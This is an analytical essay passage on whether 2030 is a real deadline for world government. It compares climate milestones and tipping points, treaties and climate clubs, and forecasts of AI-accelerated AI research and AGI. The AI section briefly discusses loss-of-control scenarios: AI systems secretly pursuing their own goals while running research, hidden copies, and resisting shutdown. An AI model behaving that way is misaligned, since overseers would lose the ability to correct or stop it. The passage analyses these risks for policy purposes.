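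The sum also changes if the danger is devastation rather than extinction. Suppose a world government cuts the chance of a disaster like those in Bostrom's definition from 50% to 10%, and people recover well enough that such a disaster destroys only 2% of the future's value. The gain is then 0.8% of that value, far less than the 4% lost through tyranny. But someone who cares mainly about people alive today might well accept a 5% risk of tyranny for a 40-point drop in the chance of such a disaster, because it could kill more than a billion of them.

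These results all compare a world government with doing nothing, but governments could also sign a treaty. If a treaty cut the extinction risk only to 7% and added no risk of tyranny, the total would be 93 points, against 91 for the world government in the original example. The treaty would be the better choice even though it reduced the extinction risk by less.

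## Climate change and the 2030 date

Czarnecki based his 2030 deadline on AI, but the year is much better known from climate politics. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published a special report on global warming of 1.5 °C. Governments had asked for it after the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which they promised to keep warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C.

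### From a model result to "twelve years left"

The IPCC compared many computer-modelled paths for the world's economy and energy use. On the paths that kept warming to 1.5 °C, or exceeded it by less than 0.1 °C, carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 were about 45% below their 2010 level and reached net zero around 2050. In its next full assessment, in 2022, the IPCC gave a similar milestone for all greenhouse gases, a 43% cut between 2019 and 2030.

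Journalists counted twelve years from the special report's release in 2018 to 2030. On the day of the release, a *Guardian* headline said the world had twelve years to limit a climate catastrophe. Within months, activists and politicians were talking as if the catastrophe itself would arrive in 2030. Myles Allen, one of the report's lead authors, asked protesters in 2019 to stop saying this. He wrote that climate change was already doing harm and that every half a degree mattered, but that the IPCC had not identified 1.5 °C as a threshold beyond which disaster would follow.

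Missing the 2030 milestone would increase warming gradually rather than suddenly, because warming depends on the total amount of CO2 that people have emitted, not on emissions in any one year. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculates that five years of CO2 emissions at the current level raise peak warming by about 0.1 °C. Postponing a whole programme of cuts by one year would therefore raise the peak by about 0.02 °C.

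UNEP has also recalculated the milestone as countries have fallen behind. *Lacklustre new 2035 climate targets barely make a dent in temperature projections*, from the Potsdam climate research institute PIK, describes the path in UNEP's 2025 report, and Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) describes the latest path.

| Assessment | Cut by 2030 | Highest warming on the path |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2018 | 45% of CO2, from 2010 | 1.5 °C, or slightly more |
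| IPCC, 2022 | 43% of greenhouse gases, from 2019 | 1.5 °C, or slightly more |
| UNEP, 2025 | 26% of greenhouse gases, from 2019 | about 1.8 °C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 18% of greenhouse gases, from 2025 | 1.7 to 1.8 °C |

The required cut has shrunk because UNEP now accepts a higher peak temperature and postpones more of the reductions. Its 2026 path would require emissions to fall by a third between 2030 and 2035.

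None of these milestones justifies a 2030 deadline for founding a world government. A government founded at the end of that year would be too late to make cuts due by then. If its purpose is to limit warming in general, founding it in 2035 instead would add roughly 0.1 °C of warming. That is a serious increase, but it would not be a point of no return unless it pushed part of the climate system past a tipping point.

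### Real points of no return

Scientists have identified more than twenty parts of the Earth system that could pass a tipping point. In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues published estimates in *Science* for sixteen of them. These are six of the best known.

| System | Warming at which it tips (range) | Time the change would take | Confidence in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 °C (1 to 2) | about 10 years | High |
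| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1 to 3) | about 2,000 years | High |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8 to 3) | about 10,000 years | High |
| Northern permafrost, abrupt thaw | 1.5 °C (1 to 2.3) | about 200 years | Medium |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (2 to 6) | about 100 years | Low |
| Atlantic overturning circulation, which warms northern Europe | 4 °C (1.4 to 8) | about 50 years | Low |

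The Global Tipping Points Report of 2025, led by the University of Exeter, lowered the estimated tipping point for coral reefs to 1.2 °C of warming, which the world has already passed. It also concluded that the Amazon could tip below 2 °C if deforestation continues. It is less clear how fast the reefs will die. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) gives two timings: a possible functional collapse within a decade and a dieback over two decades.

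*Governance of Earth system tipping points* (Milkoreit and Willcock, 2025), the 2025 report's chapter on government responses, warns that up to five tipping points could be crossed between 1.5 and 2 °C of warming, and that warming may pass 1.5 °C by 2030. Milkoreit and Willcock say there is probably very little time left to prevent several systems from tipping, but they do not expect all the systems to tip together. In 2030, coral reefs may already be changing irreversibly while the Amazon and the Atlantic circulation have yet to tip.

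The deadline differs between parts of the climate system. For the reefs, a world government founded in 2030 would come after the threshold had been passed, though it could still slow the losses by reducing pollution and further warming. For the great ice sheets, the threshold may be close, but they would have to stay past it for some time before the change became irreversible. Global Tipping Points' *Governance* says the risk rises with every 0.1 °C and every year above 1.5 °C.

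Because the exact thresholds are uncertain, the estimated risk of crossing one rises gradually with warming. Suppose that an ice sheet's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5 °C. Each extra 0.1 °C within that range then adds ten percentage points to the chance of crossing it. A five-year delay in cutting emissions would add 0.1 °C, and so ten points, whether it began in 2026 or in 2030. This is a strong reason to hurry, and Milkoreit and Willcock rightly argue that uncertainty strengthens the case for caution. But each year of delay adds about the same risk, so this argument gives no reason to single out 2030.

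### Where the climate stands in 2026

The world has warmed by about 1.4 °C, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. Warming averaged 1.55 °C in 2024, but scientists judge the Paris limit by averages over decades, so one year above 1.5 °C does not breach it. In May 2026 the World Meteorological Organization estimated a 75% chance that average warming for 2026 to 2030 will exceed 1.5 °C, the Climate Centre reports.

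The remaining carbon budget points to the same period. People can emit about 150 billion more tonnes of CO2 and still keep long-term warming to 1.5 °C, and dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) notes that this would last less than four years at the current rate. The year 2030 is therefore a reasonable estimate of when the world will lose its chance of staying below 1.5 °C, but a much less reasonable estimate of when climate change will become uncontrollable.

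Greenhouse gas emissions may be close to a peak, but this is not yet certain. In 2025 they were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2, almost the same as in 2024. They grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year from 2016, according to Carbon Brief. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% fall in CO2 from fossil fuels in 2026, partly because the conflict in Iran has reduced oil use. The projection's uncertainty range is from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, according to Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026). Total CO2 emissions are still rising, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, because emissions from peatland fires and damaged forests are increasing.

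UNEP projects 2.8 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies, 2.6 °C if countries carry out their pledges, and 2.1 °C if they also reach their long-term net-zero targets. A year earlier the estimate for the pledges was 2.3 to 2.5 °C, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). The outlook has worsened partly because UNEP no longer counts the pledge of the United States, which left the Paris Agreement, and partly because researchers revised past emissions upwards.

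If emissions do not fall in 2026, countries would have to cut them by almost 5% a year from 2027 to 2030 to follow UNEP's path with the smallest overshoot. CO2 emissions from fossil fuels fell by about that much in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy. Existing pledges would cut greenhouse gas emissions by only 5 to 8% over the five years from 2025. Even the best path offers only about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100, and it would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air. The geographer Julia Pongratz told dpa-AFX that a year of removal by new technologies offsets about thirty minutes of the world's fossil emissions.

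### Could climate change end humanity's future?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for AI. He thought that even extreme warming would leave parts of the Earth habitable, which makes it hard to explain how heat alone could kill everyone or permanently prevent recovery.

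Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, calls Ord's number largely baseless. He objects that Ord answered an easier question, whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. People could die out even if the planet remained habitable. Kemp describes a scenario in which the world has warmed by 4 °C by 2075. After a hurricane strikes New York, NATO cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This worsens international tensions, and a nuclear war destroys the spraying system. The warming that the particles had masked returns within decades, and the survivors face failing food supplies, new diseases and an altered smallpox virus that escaped from a laboratory.

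Kemp offers the story as an illustration, not a forecast. It requires several disasters in a particular order, which makes it very unlikely, though there may be many other sequences like it. Climate change causes only part of the damage in the story, and a treaty that prevented the nuclear war would save humanity even if nobody cut emissions. Kemp accepts this and also argues that no single hazard is an existential risk and that the question should be how likely a whole society is to collapse. On extinction, he says nobody knows the answer.

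*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Kemp and ten co-authors, argued that this ignorance is itself a problem and proposed a research programme on mass deaths, fragile societies and how climate change could combine with war, famine and disease. Kemp's chapter gives some evidence of neglect. More than 60% of IPCC authors surveyed by *Nature* expected at least 3 °C of warming by 2100, but less than a tenth of the mentions of temperature rise in IPCC reports concerned warming that high. Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that researchers had already given implausibly high emissions a great deal of attention, and that exaggerating the danger does harm too. Both complaints can be true, because a study may assume extreme emissions without examining how a society would break down.

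Kemp makes a good case that 1 in 1,000 is too precise, but he does not show that the true figure is much higher. The figure matters a great deal to the case for world government. The earlier example assumed that a permanent tyranny would destroy 80% of the future's value. On that assumption, a world government that removed all of Ord's 0.1% risk would do more harm than good if it raised the risk of tyranny by more than 0.125 percentage points. If the climate risk were ten times as high, the limit would still be only 1.25 points. A climate disaster that humanity survived could still kill enormous numbers of people, which is a strong reason to prevent it.

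### A treaty without penalties

The Paris Agreement legally requires each country to report its emissions and to submit a pledge every five years that goes further than its last one. Each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. A committee may help a country that falls behind but cannot punish it. Its negotiators had learned from the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding targets for rich countries. The United States never ratified that treaty, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was on course to miss its target.

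Even the Paris Agreement's procedure is hard to enforce. By the deadline in September 2025, only 60 parties, responsible for 63% of emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035, according to Qazinform's *World ‘very likely’ to exceed 1.5C climate goal in next decade*. A country can also leave the agreement with a year's notice. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. The second withdrawal was expected to add 0.1 °C of warming, according to Eos' *UN Emissions Gap Report*. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, by far the largest increase of any country.

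The annual UN climate summits make decisions by consensus. At COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, the Turkish and Australian organisers proposed a political declaration, the Antalya Pact, which accepted that warming would exceed 1.5 °C but did not mention fossil fuels. The EU, the Marshall Islands, Panama and others refused to support it, and the talks ended almost fifty hours late without a declaration (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026).

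Who was to blame for the deadlock at COP31 is disputed. Sources close to the Turkish presidency, which had its own reputation to protect, told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a mention of fossil fuels and that the EU then objected to the text on trade (*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). The EU said publicly that the draft weakened earlier promises and relied too much on capturing carbon, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. Separate talks on cutting emissions also ended without a decision. Saudi Arabia and Russia had objected to the draft, according to an Indian think tank quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

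The failure was limited. The Antalya Pact would not have obliged anyone to close a coal plant, and delegates did adopt 46 other decisions on subjects such as carbon markets and adaptation, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. Under majority voting, the countries that wanted a stronger text might have won, but they would still have had no way to make the losing side obey it.

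UNEP estimates that the world was heading for 3 to 3.5 °C of warming when the Paris Agreement was adopted in 2015, compared with 2.8 °C now. Some of the improvement comes from changes in method, and much of it from cheap solar and wind power, which the agreement encouraged but did not create. The treaty has clearly not contained the danger. But to show that a world government is necessary, its supporters also have to rule out stronger treaties and other arrangements that governments have hardly tried.

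### Ways to stop free riding

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club", whose members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make staying out expensive, so it does not have to match the carbon in each product. In his simulations, no large group of countries held together without a penalty on non-members. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, tariffs of a few per cent were enough to bring in nearly every region, but a price of $100 was much harder to sustain.

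The earlier model of ten equal countries shows why a club needs enough members at the start. Each country saves 3 by not cutting its emissions. Suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.7. Four members' tariffs cost an outsider only 2.8, so it stays out, but a fifth member raises that to 3.5, which makes joining cheaper. Every new member then raises the cost for those still outside. The club doesn't need a world government, but the first five members need a reason to begin, and they have to keep up the tariffs even when this hurts their own importers.

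The EU has taken a step in this direction. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other products have owed a charge based on the emissions from making them. They owe less if the producer has already paid a carbon price at home, so other governments have a reason to set one and keep the revenue. But the charge covers only a small share of trade and does nothing about emissions from goods that never reach Europe. A large country that objects to a club could also retaliate with tariffs. If the United States and China both did so, the club might cost its members more than they gained from it.

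Other scholars doubt that a single global agreement is the right aim. Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for her work on shared resources, had studied villages that managed pastures, fisheries and irrigation without a central authority. In 2009 she argued that cities, regions and countries should all act on climate change without waiting for a global treaty, because many cuts bring local benefits and people learn from one another's experiments. In 2011 the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor described a "regime complex", a loose set of overlapping institutions in which, for example, one group deals with forests and another with refrigerant gases. A deadlock in one need not stop the others, as COP31's 46 decisions suggest. But Keohane and Victor also warned that such a system can become chaotic, and a country can choose the body with the weakest requirements.

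*Global Tipping Points* describes present efforts as badly inadequate, but it also recommends many institutions at several levels rather than a world state. Its proposed reforms include monitoring centres for individual tipping systems.

Cheap clean technology helps in a different way, by lowering the cost of cutting emissions. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s. According to the Global Carbon Project, growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meets two thirds of the increase in the world's energy demand. Clean energy is therefore slowing the growth of fossil emissions, but it is not yet growing fast enough to make them fall steadily.

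Kemp thinks the free-rider model was wrong from the start. Fossil fuels cause so much air pollution that many countries would gain from replacing them whatever other countries did. He blames the delay mainly on fossil fuel companies, which have lobbied against climate policy and spread doubt about the science. If he is right, the main obstacle is a conflict within countries, and a world government would face it too, with the companies lobbying one government instead of nearly two hundred. Free riding still explains part of the problem, because capturing the CO2 from a cement works or paying for forests abroad does little to clean a country's own air.

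### What might still require a world authority

Countries have more reason to free-ride on carbon removal than on solar farms, because removal gives the country that pays for it neither electricity nor cleaner air. Removing the 320 billion tonnes in UNEP's path would cost $32 trillion at an assumed price of $100 a tonne. A world government could raise the money through taxes. National governments could also divide the bill by treaty, as they did on a far smaller scale for the Montreal Protocol's fund, but each would have a strong reason to pay less than its share. Most of the removal would happen long after 2030, so this is an argument for a strong authority by mid-century.

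Solar geoengineering creates the opposite problem, because it is cheap enough for one country to do alone. The method in Kemp's story, stratospheric aerosol injection, imitates large volcanic eruptions. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about 0.5 °C. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a modest programme would cost a little over $2 billion a year in its first fifteen years. The economist Martin Weitzman called this a "free-driver" problem, because the country that wants the most cooling can set the temperature for everyone. Another country might blame the spraying for a failed monsoon, whether or not it was the cause.

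The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If the spraying had been offsetting a large amount of warming and then stopped, the temperature would jump within years instead of rising over decades. Kemp regards this as the greatest danger of spraying, because a war or a pandemic could cause the breakdown. A world government might be less likely to fight such a war, but it would be a single operator whose collapse could end the spraying.

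Governments have agreed on very little about geoengineering. They failed to pass a resolution on it at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019 and again in 2024. Still, one country's programme would be much easier to control than a secret laboratory. Its aircraft would have to fly for years in view of other countries, and stopping it in the early years would do little harm because it would not yet be offsetting much warming. An agreement among the great powers could probably restrain a small state, but it could not restrain a great power determined to go ahead. A world government with a monopoly of force would have an advantage in that case.

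The geographers Joel Wainwright and Geoff Mann think that a planetary authority may emerge whether or not it is the best remedy. In *Climate Leviathan* (2018), they describe four possible political responses to climate change. "Leviathan", which they consider the most likely, is a capitalist world authority that claims the right to decide what the emergency requires, including who may emit greenhouse gases and perhaps who may cool the planet. "Climate Mao" is a similar authority that rejects capitalism. In "Behemoth", nationalists defend capitalism and refuse any world authority. Wainwright and Mann hope for "Climate X", a democratic movement that rejects both capitalism and planetary rule.

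Wainwright and Mann expect Leviathan but do not want it. Their fear resembles Thiel's, though they reach it from the political left. Of the four outcomes, Behemoth best fits the American withdrawal from Paris and the deadlock in Antalya, neither of which looks like the beginning of Leviathan.

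## Advanced AI and the 2030 date

Czarnecki gave no forecast to support his choice of 2030. Seven years later, many forecasts are available. In November 2026, one group of forecasters said that AI systems would probably take over AI research during 2027. A large panel of experts surveyed six months earlier expected AGI around 2050. The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve, but they were also forecasting different events.

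### Four different events

People who say that advanced AI will arrive by a certain year may mean any of these:

- Automated AI research: AI systems can replace the human researchers at a leading AI company.
- AGI: AI matches humans across most intellectual work.
- Superintelligence: AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.
- Loss of control: humans can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems.

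In an intelligence explosion, automated researchers would design a better AI system, which would design an even better one, until one was superintelligent. But delays could occur at every stage. A system that excels at designing AI might be bad at running a hospital or arguing a case in court, and its developer would have to train it for that work.

Going from AGI to superintelligence requires discoveries that the best human experts could not make, and these may get harder to find. Developers also need time to train a new model before they can benefit from many new methods. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, left this training time out of its computer model until August 2026. Adding it made a very fast intelligence explosion less likely in the model's results.

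Humans might keep control of a superintelligence if its developers succeed in making it accept correction. They could also lose control earlier, if a company let AI systems run its research and those systems secretly worked towards goals of their own. In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that as AI builds AI, the gap between what people want from it and what it does will either grow or shrink, and he is optimistic that developers can make it shrink. He thinks today's models usually fail in ways related to the task rather than by pursuing a hidden goal, so people can still use some AI systems to monitor others. He accepts that this could change as models improve. He also warns against taking the year in his title literally, since it could be 2035 or 2040.

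People can regain control of a single AI system by deleting it or cutting the power, as long as they know where it is running and nothing stops them. The loss of control would become irreversible if copies were running in places nobody could find, or if AI systems could defeat every attempt to shut them down. It could also become irreversible gradually, if banks, power grids and armies came to depend so heavily on AI that switching it off would cause a disaster and no government would dare to do it.

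In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes the point of no return from a visible takeover by AI. If the point of no return came first, people might found a world government while they still seemed to be in charge, but it would already be too late.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic measures how much of its AI research its Claude models lead under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is a reason for caution. Also in September, more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on the pace of AI. According to the magazine Exame, they wrote that in some tentative extrapolations, AI automates months-long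 research projects by mid-2028.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

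METR's main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power that goes into training models, did not cause the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but very tentatively. Human researchers still directed the work and mostly used AI as an assistant. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that these would not explain why it has lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.)

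The result depends a good deal on the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that different ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The index also covers tasks with easily checked answers, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to take the 80% largely on METR's word. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

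AI progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if METR is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers far more than a doubling of progress suggests. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute and better software. If each used to supply half of it and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, because half of one plus half of three is two.

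Better software in turn requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, tripling software progress without more experiments takes nine times (3²) as much work. Good ideas also get harder to find. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now lets Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put the figure at about 12, but METR considered those polls very weak evidence.

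Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company reaches it when its models improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to their development, and AI is the plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and added that they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

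### Would the acceleration feed on itself?

Faster research leads to an explosion only if AI improves faster than research gets harder. Suppose that AI does all the research and that each doubling of software quality doubles the research AI can do in a month, but each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9, because AI does 1.5 times the work at twice the speed. The third takes less than 7. In this model, software would double infinitely many times within four years. Some physical limit would stop it, but AI might far surpass humans first. If each doubling instead took 2.5 times as much research as the one before, the second would take 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress would slow.

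Computing power matters just as much, because better software does not by itself produce more chips for experiments. If research depends equally on AI labour and chips, and the number of chips stays the same, doubling the labour increases research by only about 41%. Even if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second doubling would then take nearly 13 months instead of 9.

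Nobody has good measurements of these quantities. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily labour could replace computing power. The answer was "easily" in one version of their model and "hardly at all" in another. In July 2026 Whitfill and Tom Cunningham published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note for METR about a paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. METR's team at Anthropic saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but according to Infobae the team had no confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

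The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks. METR's best-known benchmark measures a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system can complete with a given success rate. On this benchmark, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos could do tasks of about three hours with 80% success.

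Naam looked instead at real work that people at OpenAI and Google had given to AI. The systems reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure above the company's own to adjust for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates of these task lengths based on general test scores were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He found that the gap between the forecasts and the results on OpenAI's real tasks grew from June to October.

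Naam also attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

The short tasks in Naam's figures are consistent with METR's finding. An assistant that often fails can still save a researcher a lot of time if its mistakes are easy to spot. But to replace researchers, AI would have to complete long, messy projects without anyone checking each step. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence against the automation of research in 2027 than against the acceleration in 2026. However, they come from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic has not published comparable data.

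### What the forecasters expect

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive during 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Their methods gave dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, and they warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors.

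The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a much larger group and a more demanding event. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system that replaced researchers inside one company would not qualify unless the company sold it and it could also do the work of accountants and lawyers.

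On the forecasting website Metaculus, the question about the first general AI system requires the AI to pass a two-hour test in which a judge tries to tell it from a human, and to use a robot to assemble a model car. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher is an ambition and comes with no probability of success.

| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
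| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI | 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | Median of October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median of 2050 |
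| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median of 2047 |

Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The institute's experts see a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it arrives before 2100, and roughly a 20% chance without that assumption. Lifland and colleagues see a much higher chance of comparable ability more than a decade earlier.

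The forecasts have also moved quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland then moved his median for a superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of METR's report. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, but Lifland and colleagues now believe that it is. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

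The institute's experts have underestimated progress on at least one measure. In the spring they expected the best time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of almost that level, 3 hours and 6 minutes, before the survey closed. The experts answered before METR's work at Anthropic, so their next dates may be earlier. But a median that moves three years in three months could also move back, especially if the evidence came from one company and most of it remains secret.

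There is much less agreement on when people might lose control, and the following estimates are individual views rather than survey results. According to thezvi, Lifland fears it could happen within three to twelve months, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself considers it a realistic but unlikely possibility for 2027.

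### A 30% chance by 2030

Calling 2030 the deadline for founding a world authority assumes that people are certain to lose control of AI by then. Suppose instead that the chance of irreversibly losing control by the end of 2030 is 30%. That is a frightening risk, but it leaves a 70% chance that people would still be in control at the start of 2031, when an authority could still be founded.

To see what difference this makes, suppose the 30% is spread evenly over the four years from 2027 to 2030, another 30% is spread evenly over the following fifteen years, and in the remaining 40% of cases people never lose control. Suppose also that a strong authority would prevent half of the risk that remains when it starts work. A limited agreement, such as a cap on the largest training runs, would prevent only a quarter but would be quicker to set up.

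| Institution | Starts work at the end of | Risk still ahead | Risk prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong authority | 2030 | 30 points | 15 points |
| Strong authority | 2035 | 20 points | 10 points |
| Strong authority | 2040 | 10 points | 5 points |
| Limited agreement | 2028 | 45 points | about 11 points |
| Limited agreement, then strong authority | 2028 and 2035 | 45 points | about 16 points |

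The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. The strong authority is still worth founding in 2035 or even 2040. The limited agreement is worth slightly more than a strong authority that arrives seven years later. The two together do better than a strong authority founded in 2030, because the agreement covers the most dangerous years and the authority takes over afterwards.

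A 30% chance of automated AI research by 2030 would mean a smaller risk of losing control of AI by then. If half of those cases led to superintelligence by 2030, and people lost control in half of those, the risk of losing control this way would be 7.5%. A forecaster can therefore be almost certain that AI will soon take over AI research and still doubt that 2030 is the last chance to govern AI.

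Because the timing is uncertain, Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than AI may allow or if it depends on the crucial events happening by the end of 2027.

### Moving the deadline

People can move an AI deadline by changing the pace of development, just as they can move a climate deadline by changing their emissions. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates would no longer apply if companies or governments slowed development down. Suppose the remaining steps to superintelligence would take eight years at the 2024 pace. At twice that pace they would take four, and returning to the old pace would add four years. That could be enough time to finish an institution that would otherwise come too late.

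A pause in AI development may delay the danger by less time than the pause itself lasts. If companies stopped training larger models for three years but kept buying chips and improving their methods, they could make up some of the lost progress as soon as they restarted. If they made up one year's worth, the pause would have delayed the danger by only two years. The delay would also help only if people used it, for example to build the institution or to find better ways of keeping AI under control.

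If only a world government could enforce an AI slowdown, nobody could use a slowdown to gain time for founding one. The company leaders who called for slowing AI in 2026 assumed that companies and states could do it themselves. If so, the case for a world authority by 2030 is weaker, because companies and states would already have done part of its work.

### AI and climate dates compared

The 2030 date brings together AI forecasts and climate thresholds that differ in how uncertain they are and in how long people have afterwards.

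| Event | When | Time before the change is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs pass their tipping point | Probably already, at about 1.2 °C | Between one and two decades |
| Long-term warming passes 1.5 °C, near the estimated thresholds of the great ice sheets | Around 2030 | Thousands of years for the ice sheets |
| The Amazon and the Atlantic circulation tip | Probably after 2100 under current policies, but possibly much earlier | About 50 to 100 years |
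| AGI | Between 2027 and the second half of the century, or never | Unknown; superintelligence might follow within months or take decades |

Scientists can date the 1.5 °C threshold to within a few years because they can measure both the warming and the emissions that cause it. Serious forecasts for AGI span decades, and each forecaster can point to real evidence. Climate damage also unfolds more slowly. If the Atlantic circulation began to collapse in 2040, governments would have decades to prepare Europe's farms and power grids for a colder climate. Nobody knows whether governments would have even a year between the automation of AI research and a loss of control.

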